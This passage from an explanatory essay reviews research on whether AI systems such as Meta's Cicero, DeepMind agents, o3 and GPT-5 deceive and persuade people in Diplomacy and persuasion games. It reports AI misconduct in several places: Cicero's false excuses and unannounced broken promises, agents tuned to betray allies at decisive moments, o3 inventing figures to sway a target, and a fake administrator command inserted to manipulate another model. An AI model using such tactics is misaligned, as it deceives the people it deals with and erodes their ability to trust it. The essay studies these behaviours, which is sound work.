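Cicero's results do not show how much of its success came from understanding people. One measure of coordination is how often a player gave or received support for another player's move and the supported move took place. This happened 2.6 times per game with Cicero's final orders. It would have happened 2.1 times with the orders Cicero had planned before anyone spoke that turn. Talking therefore helped Cicero coordinate, but human players did so more often, at 3.5 times per game.

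Other tests suggest that Cicero's tactics mattered more than its messages. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero and only three could send messages. Those three gained at most about 0.2 more supply centres with meaningful messages than with messages copied at random from old games, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres. But copies of Cicero are poor stand-ins for people, who may need more persuading before they cooperate.

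Meta's own simulations had a similar problem. Against six programs that imitated human players, Cicero's score fell from 32% to 14% when it could not send messages. But it did no worse when the researchers removed the intents and the filters, and much better when it sent more messages. The imitators had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, so almost any messages would lead them to cooperate.

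### Beliefs and intentions

Some writers accept Meta's description of Cicero at face value. *An AI Theory of Mind Will Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (2024) treats Cicero as having a theory of mind, and quotes one of Cicero's researchers, who said the work was about "understanding the beliefs, goals and intentions of the other players". The terms "beliefs", "goals" and "intentions" fit Cicero to different degrees.

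It is reasonable to say that Cicero inferred "intentions" if the word means the moves a player was planning. Cicero estimated these from what players said and revised its estimates when they said something new. But it mostly assumed their goals, treating everyone as wanting a high score and differing only in how closely they followed habit. If Turkey announces that it no longer cares about winning and just wants to ruin Austria, a human player can work out what follows from that. Cicero could respond only through the anchor policy, which might have learned from past games that people who write such things tend to attack.

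Of the three terms, "beliefs" fits Cicero least well. Cicero kept track of which messages each player had seen, but it had no explicit record of what anyone thought was true. Suppose England keeps a fleet in the Channel, either because it fears an attack from France or because it has heard that Germany is coming. The two beliefs lead to the same move but call for different reassurances. A thoughtful human player would try to find out which belief England held, perhaps by asking. Cicero could compare the likely effects of a few messages, but its intents gave it no way to ask a question just to learn the answer, or to explain its reasons. "Predicting moves from conversation" would have been a more exact description.

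Meta's *CICERO* (2022), a publicity piece, also goes further than the paper when it warns that an agent will quickly lose if it cannot recognise that someone is probably bluffing. Cicero dealt with bluffs only indirectly, by estimating what the sender stood to gain. Many people judge a salesman the same way, but people also remember who has cheated them and carry opinions about character from one turn to the next. Cicero's predictions could reflect old quarrels, since its models read past messages as well as current ones, but the oldest messages dropped out when the record grew too long.

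Cicero judged its messages only by the current turn's moves, so it also could not plan how to win over a player it would need later, although Meta had claimed it could. It estimated future value from the board and recent orders, not from anything players had said. A human player may decide not to betray Austria because Austria would be angry and spend the rest of the game getting even. Cicero might expect Austria to strike back if the position favoured it, but it could not account for Austria feeling betrayed over a broken promise.

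Cicero could also lose track of what it had said. In one test game, it was playing Austria and asked Italy to move an army to Venice. Later in the conversation, it told Italy that it was not a fan of the move. Italy, played by one of the researchers, pointed out that the move had been Cicero's idea.

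## Did Cicero deceive and persuade more than human players do?

Cicero probably did not deceive and persuade more than human players do, according to the only researchers who have counted. But they counted promises about moves, and Cicero also misled people in ways that involved no promise.

Cicero's developers, Bakhtin and colleagues, wrote that they had kept its dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, said they designed it never to backstab anyone intentionally, since every message matched its plans at the time. But he added that "sometimes it changes its mind".

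Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined transcripts of Cicero's games and called it "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. An AI can meet this definition without beliefs or goals of its own, because the test is whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human. They also argue that an honest commitment requires the speaker to mean the promise when making it and then to keep it. Lewis had already conceded that Cicero sometimes failed to keep its promises, so the dispute is about whether it meant them.

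### The North Sea

The main evidence against Cicero comes from a game in which it played France. It asked Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, off England's coast, and the two agreed on an invasion. Cicero then told England that it would support England there if anyone attacked. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany to go ahead and mentioned that England thought it had French support.

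Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it planned the attack with Germany before it promised England anything. But that timing rules out only a single change of mind. Cicero revised its plan with every message, so it could have planned the attack while writing to Germany, switched to defending England while writing to England, and then switched back. Each message would have matched its plan at the time, so a person who did the same would be an unreliable ally but not necessarily a liar.

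The opening message to Germany could have come from a player who was scheming or one who was wavering. The promise to England is harder to explain as a scheme. Cicero's planned move guided its messages to every player, so if it was still planning the attack, that plan should have guided its message to England too. The promise could also have been a mistake, since Cicero's messages did not always match its plan. The transcript alone can't show which explanation is right, but a record of Cicero's plan when it wrote to England would.

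The final message to Germany looks bad on any reading, because Cicero was no longer planning to support England and presented England's mistake to Germany as a reason to attack. A seller who promises to hold a car until Saturday, then accepts a better offer on Thursday without telling the first buyer, may have meant the promise, but she has still let him rely on something she knows is false. Cicero had no rule requiring it to tell a player that it had dropped a promise.

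Park and colleagues' other examples are easier to classify. In one, Cicero agreed with England to keep troops out of an area and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another, Cicero was playing Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia's player asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to betray it first. Lewis's account covers both examples because Cicero could have meant each promise when it made it.

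After a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The team's controls tied its messages to its moves on the board but did little to stop it from making false claims about a personal life. It had learned to write from people, who could truthfully give such an answer.

### The unread message

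Gwern suspected that Cicero might be dishonest as a whole even if its parts were honest, and compared honesty to security and reliability, which a system can lack even if each of its components works properly. Gwern feared that Cicero's planner had learned to favour plans that left allies exposed. Nobody has shown that it did, but one of Cicero's developers has described a simpler way in which honest parts produced a dishonest result.

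Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers. One comes from Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero. When Cicero planned something that another player would dislike, the language model wrote several messages that were honest about the plan. A filter then rejected them all because sending them would hurt Cicero's position, so Cicero stayed silent. (As published, this filter never dropped every candidate, so other filters may have removed the rest.)

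On the next turn, if Cicero still planned to work with that player, it often apologised for not having seen the player's message in time and said it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes it learned this from human players, who often make the same excuse after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero did not repeat it to the same person. Players tended to forgive what looked like an understandable mistake and keep cooperating.

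The excuse was false, and it helped Cicero keep both the gains from its move and the ally it had annoyed. But the language model had first offered honest messages, the filter had only withheld harmful ones, and the apology imitated what people usually say. This supports Gwern's general point, though not the particular mechanism. Zijlstra gives no figures, so it is unclear how often this happened, but he is a credible source on this point because he helped build Cicero and generally defends its honesty.

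Zijlstra also describes a game against Diplodocus, a related Meta program that plays Diplomacy without conversation. He was Austria and Diplodocus was Italy. It moved into one of his home supply centres, which players usually treat as an act of war, but then built fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his when this had no tactical use. Zijlstra read this as an offer of friendship. He began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack". It may not have planned the whole sequence, but it misled an expert without sending any messages, so controls on what an AI writes would not have prevented this.

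### Twenty-four games with people

These cases show that Cicero could mislead people. To find out whether it did so more than people mislead one another, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games with players from Diplomacy forums. They paid the players at least $70 for about three hours. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. The researchers told the players in advance that they would face an AI and asked them to guess which opponents were human.

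Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. It also finished with more supply centres on average than the human players did with each of the seven countries, though the gap ranged from 4.1 against 3.9 for Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 for Austria.

Before each round of talks, the human players entered the orders they planned to give. For Cicero, the researchers used the moves in its logged intents. They trained a program to translate messages into moves so that they could compare what players said with what they did. If a player agreed to a move and then did not order it, the program recorded a broken commitment. If a player adopted someone else's suggestion that was not in their original plan, it recorded a successful persuasion. The human players also marked which of their own messages were lies and which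 of the messages they received seemed to be lies.

| In dealings with human players | Cicero | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Messages containing a broken commitment | 0.76% (53 of 6,960) | 1.5% (35 of 2,276) |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

On these figures, Cicero broke its word half as often as human players did and was half as persuasive, but people suspected it of lying twice as often.

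The figures for broken commitments need the most caution. Experts checked the program's work on about 4,800 messages and found that only 20 of the 39 it had flagged contained a broken commitment (a precision of 0.51). It also missed 8 that did. The true rates could therefore be quite different from the ones in the table.

The comparison between Cicero and humans may still hold. The program wrongly flagged 19 of about 4,760 honest messages, or 0.4%. If its error rate was the same for Cicero and humans, subtracting these false alarms leaves about 0.4% for Cicero and 1.1% for humans, which favors Cicero even more. But the program handled complex English poorly. If it wrongly flagged people's messages several times as often as Cicero's, the difference could disappear.

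The program looked only at moves, so it did not count a lie such as promising a lasting alliance and then attacking the next turn. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that people often lie about relationships in this way, so the program probably missed many human lies. But it would also have missed Cicero's false claim about a girlfriend and its excuse about the unread message. Nobody knows whether Cicero or the human players would look more deceptive if a study counted every kind of lie.

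The players' suspicions are a poor guide to who was lying. They suspected 162 of the messages they received from other humans, but the senders had marked only five of those as lies. They also knew that an AI was playing, and their accuracy at spotting Cicero rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game, on a scale where 1 is perfect. So they may have distrusted Cicero partly because they knew what it was. In a survey after the games, 45% of responses agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that the AI players had.

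People also lied more to Cicero than to one another. They marked as lies 273 of their messages to Cicero (about 5%) and 45 of their messages to other humans (about 2%). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that the players expected Cicero not to hold a grudge. No matching figure exists for Cicero because it could not be asked to label its own lies.

Persuasion was measured better, since about 81% of the successes the program recorded were real. Cicero and the humans tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, but the humans succeeded about twice as often with other humans. Distrust of a known AI could explain some of this. Cicero's method may explain more of it, because Cicero tended to propose moves that the other player was already fairly likely to make, and a player who already planned a move could not be persuaded to make it.

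Humans were only slightly better than other copies of Cicero at persuading Cicero, succeeding 8.6% of the time compared with 7.0%. Whatever made the human players persuasive seems to have worked mainly on other humans. It may have been charm, a sense of what a particular person was worried about, or just the fact that they were human.

### When cheating pays

Adam Lerer, one of the researchers who built Cicero, said that they had given up on deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt it later. Zijlstra similarly says that a player has to lie sparingly, because each lie makes the victim less trusting.

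In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tested AI players against each other. The programs could not converse but could agree on contracts for the next turn. A contract either committed two players not to attack each other or specified exactly what each would do. The programs simulated what was likely to happen under different contracts and looked for ones that benefited both sides. When contracts were binding, programs that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as similar programs that could not.

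The researchers then allowed some programs to break their contracts. The simplest ones ignored their contracts when choosing moves. More sophisticated ones looked for the move that would benefit them most if the partner kept its side of the contract. These won two or three times as often as programs that always kept their contracts.

Two kinds of punishment reduced the advantage. Some programs refused to negotiate again with anyone who had cheated them. Others, called sanctioning agents, set out to harm the cheat for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised

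own chance of winning − α × the cheat's chance of winning

With α set to 1, as in the experiments, a sanctioning agent would give up two percentage points of its own chance of winning to lower the cheat's chance by three. When most of the players were sanctioning agents, cheats won less often than the sanctioning agents did.

Kramár and colleagues then tuned a cheating agent to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents. It learned to wait for a turn when it had a lot to gain and its opponents had little strength left to retaliate. It kept 99.8% of its contracts not to attack and 99.7% of those on specific moves. In the games where it did cheat, it first did so late, on average at turn 82 of 101 for contracts not to attack. It won slightly more than half of those games, but it had chosen to cheat when it was already in a good position. Overall, it won only 1.0–1.7% more often than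 the sanctioning agents.

The researchers note that people sometimes play Diplomacy the same way, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal near the end. A count of broken promises would make such a player look almost perfectly honest. Cicero's 0.76% has the same limitation, because a trivial broken promise counts as much as one that makes an ally lose the game.

The agent tuned to cheat had learned when retaliation would hurt it. Cicero could not learn when something it said would bring such retaliation, so its developers had to build in some restraint. Human opponents could provide the rest by punishing deception, but this sets back the punisher's own game, and a player may prefer to leave it to someone else. Kramár and colleagues found that even their agents designed to punish cheating had some incentive to stop.

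### Language models at the board

Cicero needed a purpose-built planner and millions of messages from human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents open software that lets ordinary language models play the full game with no special training. The software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves, and gives the model time to negotiate before it submits orders.

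To measure reliability, the researchers had four models play France in eight games each, against other AI players. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the promises France made, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%, and the other two fell in between. The rates varied greatly by type of promise.

| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
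|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues think this pattern suggests that the models understood which promises would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that promises of support are harder to keep. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires the right order for the right unit. In the researchers' main tests, the game rejected 6–14% of the models' orders, and support orders gave particular trouble. Some of the apparent betrayals were probably mistakes by models that could not carry out what they had promised.

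These rates can't be compared directly with Cicero's 0.76%, because Wongkamjan and colleagues divided broken commitments by all messages, most of which contained no promise, while Duffy and colleagues divided them by promises. Duffy and colleagues also had no human players for comparison, and people in the same conditions might have broken a third of their promises too.

In a separate experiment, the researchers set up a position in which all six other players considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy. The most effective method was a fake administrator's command inserted into a message, which improved the other player's attitude 31% of the time, compared with 11% for lies. But every target was the same small model, Mistral Small, and a human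 player probably wouldn't have fallen for the fake command.

Strong models did not always exploit their allies. OpenAI's o3 kept unusually good relations with other players even as its army grew. When the researchers removed all conversation, its lead over Kimi K2 increased from 0.65 to 3.1 points on their scoring scale. They suspected that o3 had been reluctant to take territory from its allies, but they based this guess on only one pair of models.

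Researchers have directly compared human players' messages with those of language models, but only for style. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 rounds of negotiation from human games and had three small models write a reply in each. Another model checked the replies for eight tactics, including proposing moves, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising and offering reassurance. All three models offered reassurance and shared personal thoughts less than people did. In the human games, players who used any of the eight tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. The links were modest, though, and players in strong positions may simply have had more to talk about.

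Li and colleagues made the models' style more human by training them further on 18,420 messages from players who had gained ground. But the models never played a game, so it is unknown whether the new style would have persuaded anyone. The study did not measure lying.

More recently, *Age of LLM* (2026) tested 15 models in a two-player war game in which neither side could see everything and both could send non-binding messages. Near the end of the game, 28% of the messages from losing models made threats that the sender could not carry out. Models also announced that they were building a silo only 14% of the time, compared with 41% for tanks. They may have been hiding the silos, but the researchers could not rule out that the models just forgot to mention them. No humans played, and bluffing from a losing position is common among people too.

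Nobody appears to have published a study testing the strongest models of 2026 against skilled people in full games of Diplomacy, so the comparison with human conduct in this game still rests on Cicero. It seems to have broken its word about moves less often than the people it played, and it was clearly worse at changing their minds. Its makers were too generous in calling it largely honest, because they judged it mainly by whether its messages matched its current plan. A player who goes quiet before an attack and then claims not to have seen the message is being dishonest, though most Diplomacy players will have met a human who does this.

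## Do language models work out other minds in the way people do?

Meta's engineers wrote down how Cicero should predict other players, so anyone can look up its method. Nobody wrote such a method for general language models. Any method they have for working out what others think comes from text and later training, and researchers have to infer it from tests.

Early tests gave confusing results. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, recount how Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new false-belief stories, so that models could not have memorised them. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that small changes to such stories could make its predecessor, GPT-3.5, fail. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label because they can't see inside.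 When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person believed it contained chocolate.

Neither result shows much about how models reach their answers. Pi and colleagues found in 2025 that many of the errors on Ullman's stories came from weak knowledge of the physical world, and that models often recovered once the story spelled out that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. And a model can pass the test with Sally's marble by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without using the idea of a belief. Models can also predict correctly what someone thinks and then fail to act on that prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes literal theory of mind, stating what someone thinks, from functional theory of mind, acting accordingly.

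### A game of selective telling

A better test would make success depend on what the other person is thinking. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a persuasion test of this kind in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. They designed it to measure planning theory of mind, which means using a causal model of another person's mind to plan how to change what that person believes or does.

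A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, each of which may raise, lower or not change three things. In a scenario about AI policy, these are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The persuader has to get the target to choose one particular proposal.

The table below adapts one of the paper's examples, with some effects filled in to keep the sums simple. The target likes all three things, so each increase adds one point and each decrease subtracts one. The persuader wants proposal A. The target does not know about the effects in brackets.

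| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Target's score at the start | After hearing two facts | After hearing all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (+1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | (+1) | (+1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | (−1) | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target initially prefers C. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and that C makes models less safe, the target will prefer A. If the persuader also describes B's effects, the target will prefer B. Revealing only A's benefit is not enough, because A and C would then tie at one point each. Which facts to reveal also depends on the target's preferences, since a target who disliked fast development would count that effect against A.

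A persuader who reveals facts at random will rarely succeed. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference. After n random draws, with repeats allowed, the chance of having revealed both necessary facts and neither harmful one is

(7^n − 2 × 6^n + 5^n) / 9^n

The 7^n term is the number of sequences that avoid both harmful facts, and the other two terms together subtract those that miss a necessary fact. The chance peaks at about 7.5%, when n is 6.

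In the first experiment, 124 people and o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that reasons at length before it answers, each tried to persuade a simple bot. The bot chose whichever proposal scored highest on the facts it had. It accepted everything it was told and answered questions truthfully, but it never volunteered information. The persuader could see the bot's information and preferences in half of the games and had to ask about them in the other half. In the second and third experiments, people took the bot's place.

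| Share of games the persuader won | o3, states hidden | People, states hidden | o3, states revealed | People, states revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Against people acting out assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Against people with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the bot knew and liked. When it could see this information, it won about three times as often as people did. People did no better with the information than without it. Perhaps they found it hard to work out which facts to reveal, since the game involves a lot of arithmetic.

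The conversations suggest that o3 did badly because it asked less than people did and revealed more. When the bot's knowledge and wishes were hidden, people asked about them 6.1 times per game and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 times and revealed 5.3 facts. In one game, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up progress and increasing trust, and only later learned that the bot disliked both. It then claimed that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as the other effects, although the game gave no sizes for any effect. It used these invented numbers to argue that the bot should choose A, but the bot didn't.

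An earlier version of the study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), tested o1-preview, an older reasoning model, and found much the same pattern. The model won 78% of games with revealed states and about 18% with hidden ones. Its first message gave away 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. The researchers then changed the instructions for the hidden condition. A hint that the model might ask about the target's preferences helped little. But the model won 60% of games after seeing an example of a perfect game, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly at every turn whether to ask or tell. Each of these figures comes from only 20 games. Still, o1-preview could evidently use what it learned by asking, even though it seldom asked enough.

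### People are easier to persuade than the bot

The bot was a strange conversation partner because it never volunteered anything. In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues had people play the target, gave them likes and dislikes to act out, and paid them a bonus for choosing well. o3 did far better against them than against the bot. With hidden states, it led human persuaders by 51% to 34%, a gap that could be chance in a sample of 87 games. With revealed states, its lead was too large to be chance.

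o3 had not learned to ask. With hidden states, it asked about the target's knowledge or wishes only 0.4 times per game, less than a tenth as often as it had asked the bot. The researchers also worked out what the rational bot would have chosen after each of these conversations. It would have sided with the persuader 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person.

Judged by the values they were acting out, the human targets almost never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose better, so this result does not show that they were gullible. Sometimes two proposals looked equally good, and a person could agree to the persuader's choice without losing anything, while the bot always kept its earlier choice. People also said what they wanted without being asked, so o3 had less to find out.

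In the third experiment, the targets chose according to their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. A persuader could now win by changing what someone cared about as well as what they knew. With hidden states, the results for o3 and the human persuaders were again too similar to tell apart. With revealed states, meaning the persuader could see some of the target's survey answers, o3 won 94% of games and people won 54%.

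The 94% is 17 wins in 18 games. The researchers had excluded every game in which the target's opening choice did not fit the survey answers, which removed 78% of o3's games in that condition. When they put those games back, o3 was still clearly ahead with revealed states, and its lead with hidden states became statistically significant too. So the exclusions probably did not create o3's advantage, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

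Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 won by flooding the conversation with information. Its messages were two and a half to three times as long as people's, and it revealed more facts. But their statistical checks give this explanation little support. The number of facts revealed had no clear effect on success in either experiment with human targets, and in the second experiment longer messages were associated with less success after controlling for who was writing.

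The sample conversations suggest that o3 relied instead on fluent answers to people's doubts. Discussing ocean energy with one person, o3 explained that 2% of a project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. It made this up, since the game specified only whether each proposal raised or lowered three things. It had a similar answer for nearly every doubt the person raised. Answering what someone has just said requires attention to the conversation but little insight into what they have left unsaid.

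### Association or cause

Moore and colleagues explain the results by proposing that people and o3 have different styles of theory of mind. An associative theory of mind links cues to behaviour, which makes it possible to predict what people tend to do after saying a certain thing. A causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as the hidden causes of behaviour, which also makes it possible to work out what would happen if one of them changed.

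The car dealer who has heard the same story from two hundred buyers can set a price by association alone. The woman selling her own car can go further if she understands that this buyer will pay more because he has no other way to get to work. She can work out that a lift from a colleague would weaken her position, even if no buyer has ever mentioned one, and she might casually ask how he has been getting to work this week.

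On this account, people have both styles and o3 has only the associative one. It could match known preferences to facts, but it did not notice that it lacked information and try to get it. The researchers allow for other explanations. o3 may have trouble planning over many steps or keeping track of who knows what, or the bot's unhelpful manner may have discouraged it. Errors by the program that sorted messages into questions and disclosures could also have contributed, although the program agreed with a human checker on about nine messages in ten.

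The results with revealed states fit this account less well. To win those games, o3 had to work out how the bot would choose if new information changed its beliefs, and it did so correctly far more often than people did. It may have solved the game as a calculation, without considering the bot's mind, but the same could be true of a person who won. The strongest evidence for a difference is therefore that o3 did not seek the information it needed. Moore and colleagues consider seeking such information a central part of theory of mind, because a persuader who asks the right question must already have some idea of what the other person might be thinking.

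People did not use this ability much either. Against human targets with hidden states, they asked only 1.6 questions per game in the second experiment and 1.3 in the third, and their conversations would almost never have persuaded the rational bot. Even against the bot, some people won every game and others won none. The experiments show that some people can plan around a target's hidden state when they have to, but in ordinary persuasion people mostly make a general case for what they want, as o3 does.

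### Arranging what others see

People can also change beliefs without saying anything, as Anne does when she moves Sally's marble. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of a small simulated world and told them what its characters should end up believing. The goal might be for Liam to think the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. A model could let Liam see the machine in the kitchen, send him out of the room and then move it. Harder tasks combined up to three such goals or involved beliefs about beliefs.

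Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people split the same tasks among themselves, using a click-and-drag display. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to beat the human group. The people were online workers who had passed two easy practice tasks, not experts.

GPT-5's success is consistent with o3's failure against the bot. GPT-5 could see everything that mattered, and the characters always went where it sent them. It had to plan around other minds without having to work out what was in them. Its task was closer to the games in which o3 could see what the bot knew and wanted.

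Both people and models succeeded more often at producing true beliefs than false ones. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on a false-belief task were about a sixth of those on a true-belief task. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal, since it suggests that models may be better at honest tasks than deceptive ones. The signal is weak, because producing a false belief takes extra work (the character must miss something) and the experiment did not measure whether models were reluctant to deceive. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model in the study.

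Slater and colleagues say their results do not show whether the models and people used similar processes, but there are hints that they did not. The tasks took place in five settings, including a hotel, a hospital and a wedding reception, and the setting did not affect the logic. People's success rate varied by about one percentage point between settings, and GPT-5's by nearly five. The researchers suggest that the models may rely more on associations between words, while people seem to apply one general ability.

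### Reading an opponent

Repeated games are another way to compare how people and models reason, because choices over many rounds show how a player responds to an opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, much like the players in the guessing contest. The best reply is to reason exactly one level deeper than the program. GPT-5 did this against all three programs, and it scored higher as their level rose. People adapted well to the level-0 program but not to the level-2 program, and their scores fell slightly as the level rose.

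Some of GPT-5's advantage may have come from having a written record of the last ten rounds, while people had to rely on memory. GPT-5 also had no time limit, whereas people had three seconds per move.

In a second game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The researchers fitted several formulas to the players' choices, each representing a different way of learning about an opponent. The same formula fitted both people and GPT-5 best. It describes second-order reasoning, in which a player considers how their own moves will change what the opponent expects. But when the researchers used the formula to simulate new games, it reproduced people's behaviour well and GPT-5's only in part. The simulated GPT-5 changed its choice in 43% of rounds and the real one in 53%, so the formula may leave out something that GPT-5 is doing.

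The same study suggests that how a model reasons about opponents can depend on a single instruction. When the researchers only asked GPT-4.1, an older model, for its choice, it shirked in about 95% of rounds and earned much less than people did. When they told it to predict the employer's move first, it earned about as much as people did, and the second-order formula now fitted its choices best.

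Memory also affects how language models reason about other minds. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Anthropic's Claude play poker against one another in 20 sessions of 100 hands each. In half of the sessions, the players could keep notes between hands. Those players began with labels such as "aggressive player" and progressed to predicting what an opponent would do in a particular situation. Some used second-order reasoning, noting for example that an opponent knew they played cautiously and would therefore believe their bluffs. One player wrote of an opponent, "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn", then raised three times with a weak hand until Doyle folded.

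Players without notes also bluffed, but the researchers coded none of those bluffs as based on what the player expected a particular opponent to do. When players had notes, such bluffs appeared in 18% of hands if they also had advice on poker strategy and in 12% if they didn't. Nobody had told the players to deceive anyone, although bluffing is an ordinary part of poker.

The contrast between players with and without notes is probably overstated. Language models did the coding, apparently from the notes, and the instructions forbade the other players to write any. Those players may have formed opinions of their opponents without recording them. Only 55% of the labels in the notes matched how the opponent differed from the rest of the table, which is not clearly better than a coin toss. This may be because all the players were copies of the same model. Lin and Hou had no human players for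 comparison, but people at a poker table also form confident opinions on little evidence.

### Looking inside

Behaviour alone cannot show how a model reaches its answers, so some researchers examine its internal activity. They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read information from the numbers inside a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study of two small models reading false-belief stories. Probes could separately recover what the character believed and what was really true, so the models represented the two separately. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, adds that researchers could change a model's answers about beliefs by altering its activity along the directions the probes had found. This suggests that the models use the information the probes found.

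The models' representations of a character's beliefs were also fragile. They shifted with irrelevant changes in wording, while the representations of reality were fairly stable. Small changes to a story can likewise change a model's answer.

A language model may not need machinery specialised for minds to keep a separate record of someone's belief. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) traced how an open model with 14 billion parameters solves false-belief problems. One group of components, in the middle layers, detects that a representation differs from the current state of the world. Another group, in later layers, retrieves the answer. They compared false beliefs, such as Sally's about her marble, with other mismatches, such as a photograph that no longer matches the scene, and concluded that general mechanisms account for much of how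 the model solves these problems. They leave open whether the model also has computations specific to beliefs.

All of this work concerns fairly small models whose internals researchers can inspect. The evidence about the newest models is mostly test scores. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested several models on 1,800 questions about higher-order theory of mind in September 2026. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 59.4% correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 59.1%. A more structured method, called HopTrace, raised both to about 71%. These runs did not use the models' extended thinking, so they probably understate what the models can do. The improvement with HopTrace also shows that performance depends heavily on the procedure a model follows, as it did for GPT-4.1.

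Nobody seems to have published results for a model newer than o3 on the persuasion game, and both o3 and GPT-5 have since been superseded, so newer models may not share o3's failure to ask. On present evidence, language models probably do work out other minds differently from people. The models in these studies were often better than people at calculating what follows from a known state of mind, but they were less consistent across settings, and o3 was worse at finding out what it had not been told. The difference is more complicated than models relying on association and people on causal understanding.

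### Safer, or harder to predict?

An AI's weakness at asking questions offers little protection to someone it already has information about. The rational bot, which volunteered nothing, resisted o3 in 94% of the games in which the bot's knowledge and wishes were hidden. But few people talk like the bot, and an AI may not need to ask. A company could give it a customer's purchase history or earlier conversations, which would put it in the position where o3 was strongest. Nguyen also cites work in which language models inferred people's age, education and social status from their writing, even after someone had tried to anonymise it.

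The weakness also looks easy to fix. When the rules made o1-preview choose between asking and telling, it went from losing most of its games to winning most of them. Anyone who wanted a persuader that asks more questions could write similar instructions.

This difference makes AI systems harder to judge by human standards. An employer who watches a salesman handle five customers has a fair idea of how he will handle the sixth, but a model's success at one task can be a poor guide to how it will do on a closely related one. In the simulated world, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question about a false-belief situation correctly in 81% of cases but brought the situation about in only 48%. GPT-5 scored 77% on the questions and 80% on the actions, and in 74 of the 440 tasks it produced the required beliefs after failing the questions about them. A safety test that relied on questions would have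 overestimated Claude and missed some of what GPT-5 could do.

Developers do have some ways to check a model that an employer doesn't have with a salesman. They can replay a conversation with one fact changed, read the model's notes or examine its internal activity. But these checks only help if developers run them, and the person talking to the model can't. A buyer who notices a seller asking careful questions knows to watch what he says. If an AI talks to him without asking anything, he may conclude that it has no special insight into him. He might well be right about o3, but it could still change his mind without that insight.

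## Does it matter whether the AI has intentions and feelings of its own?

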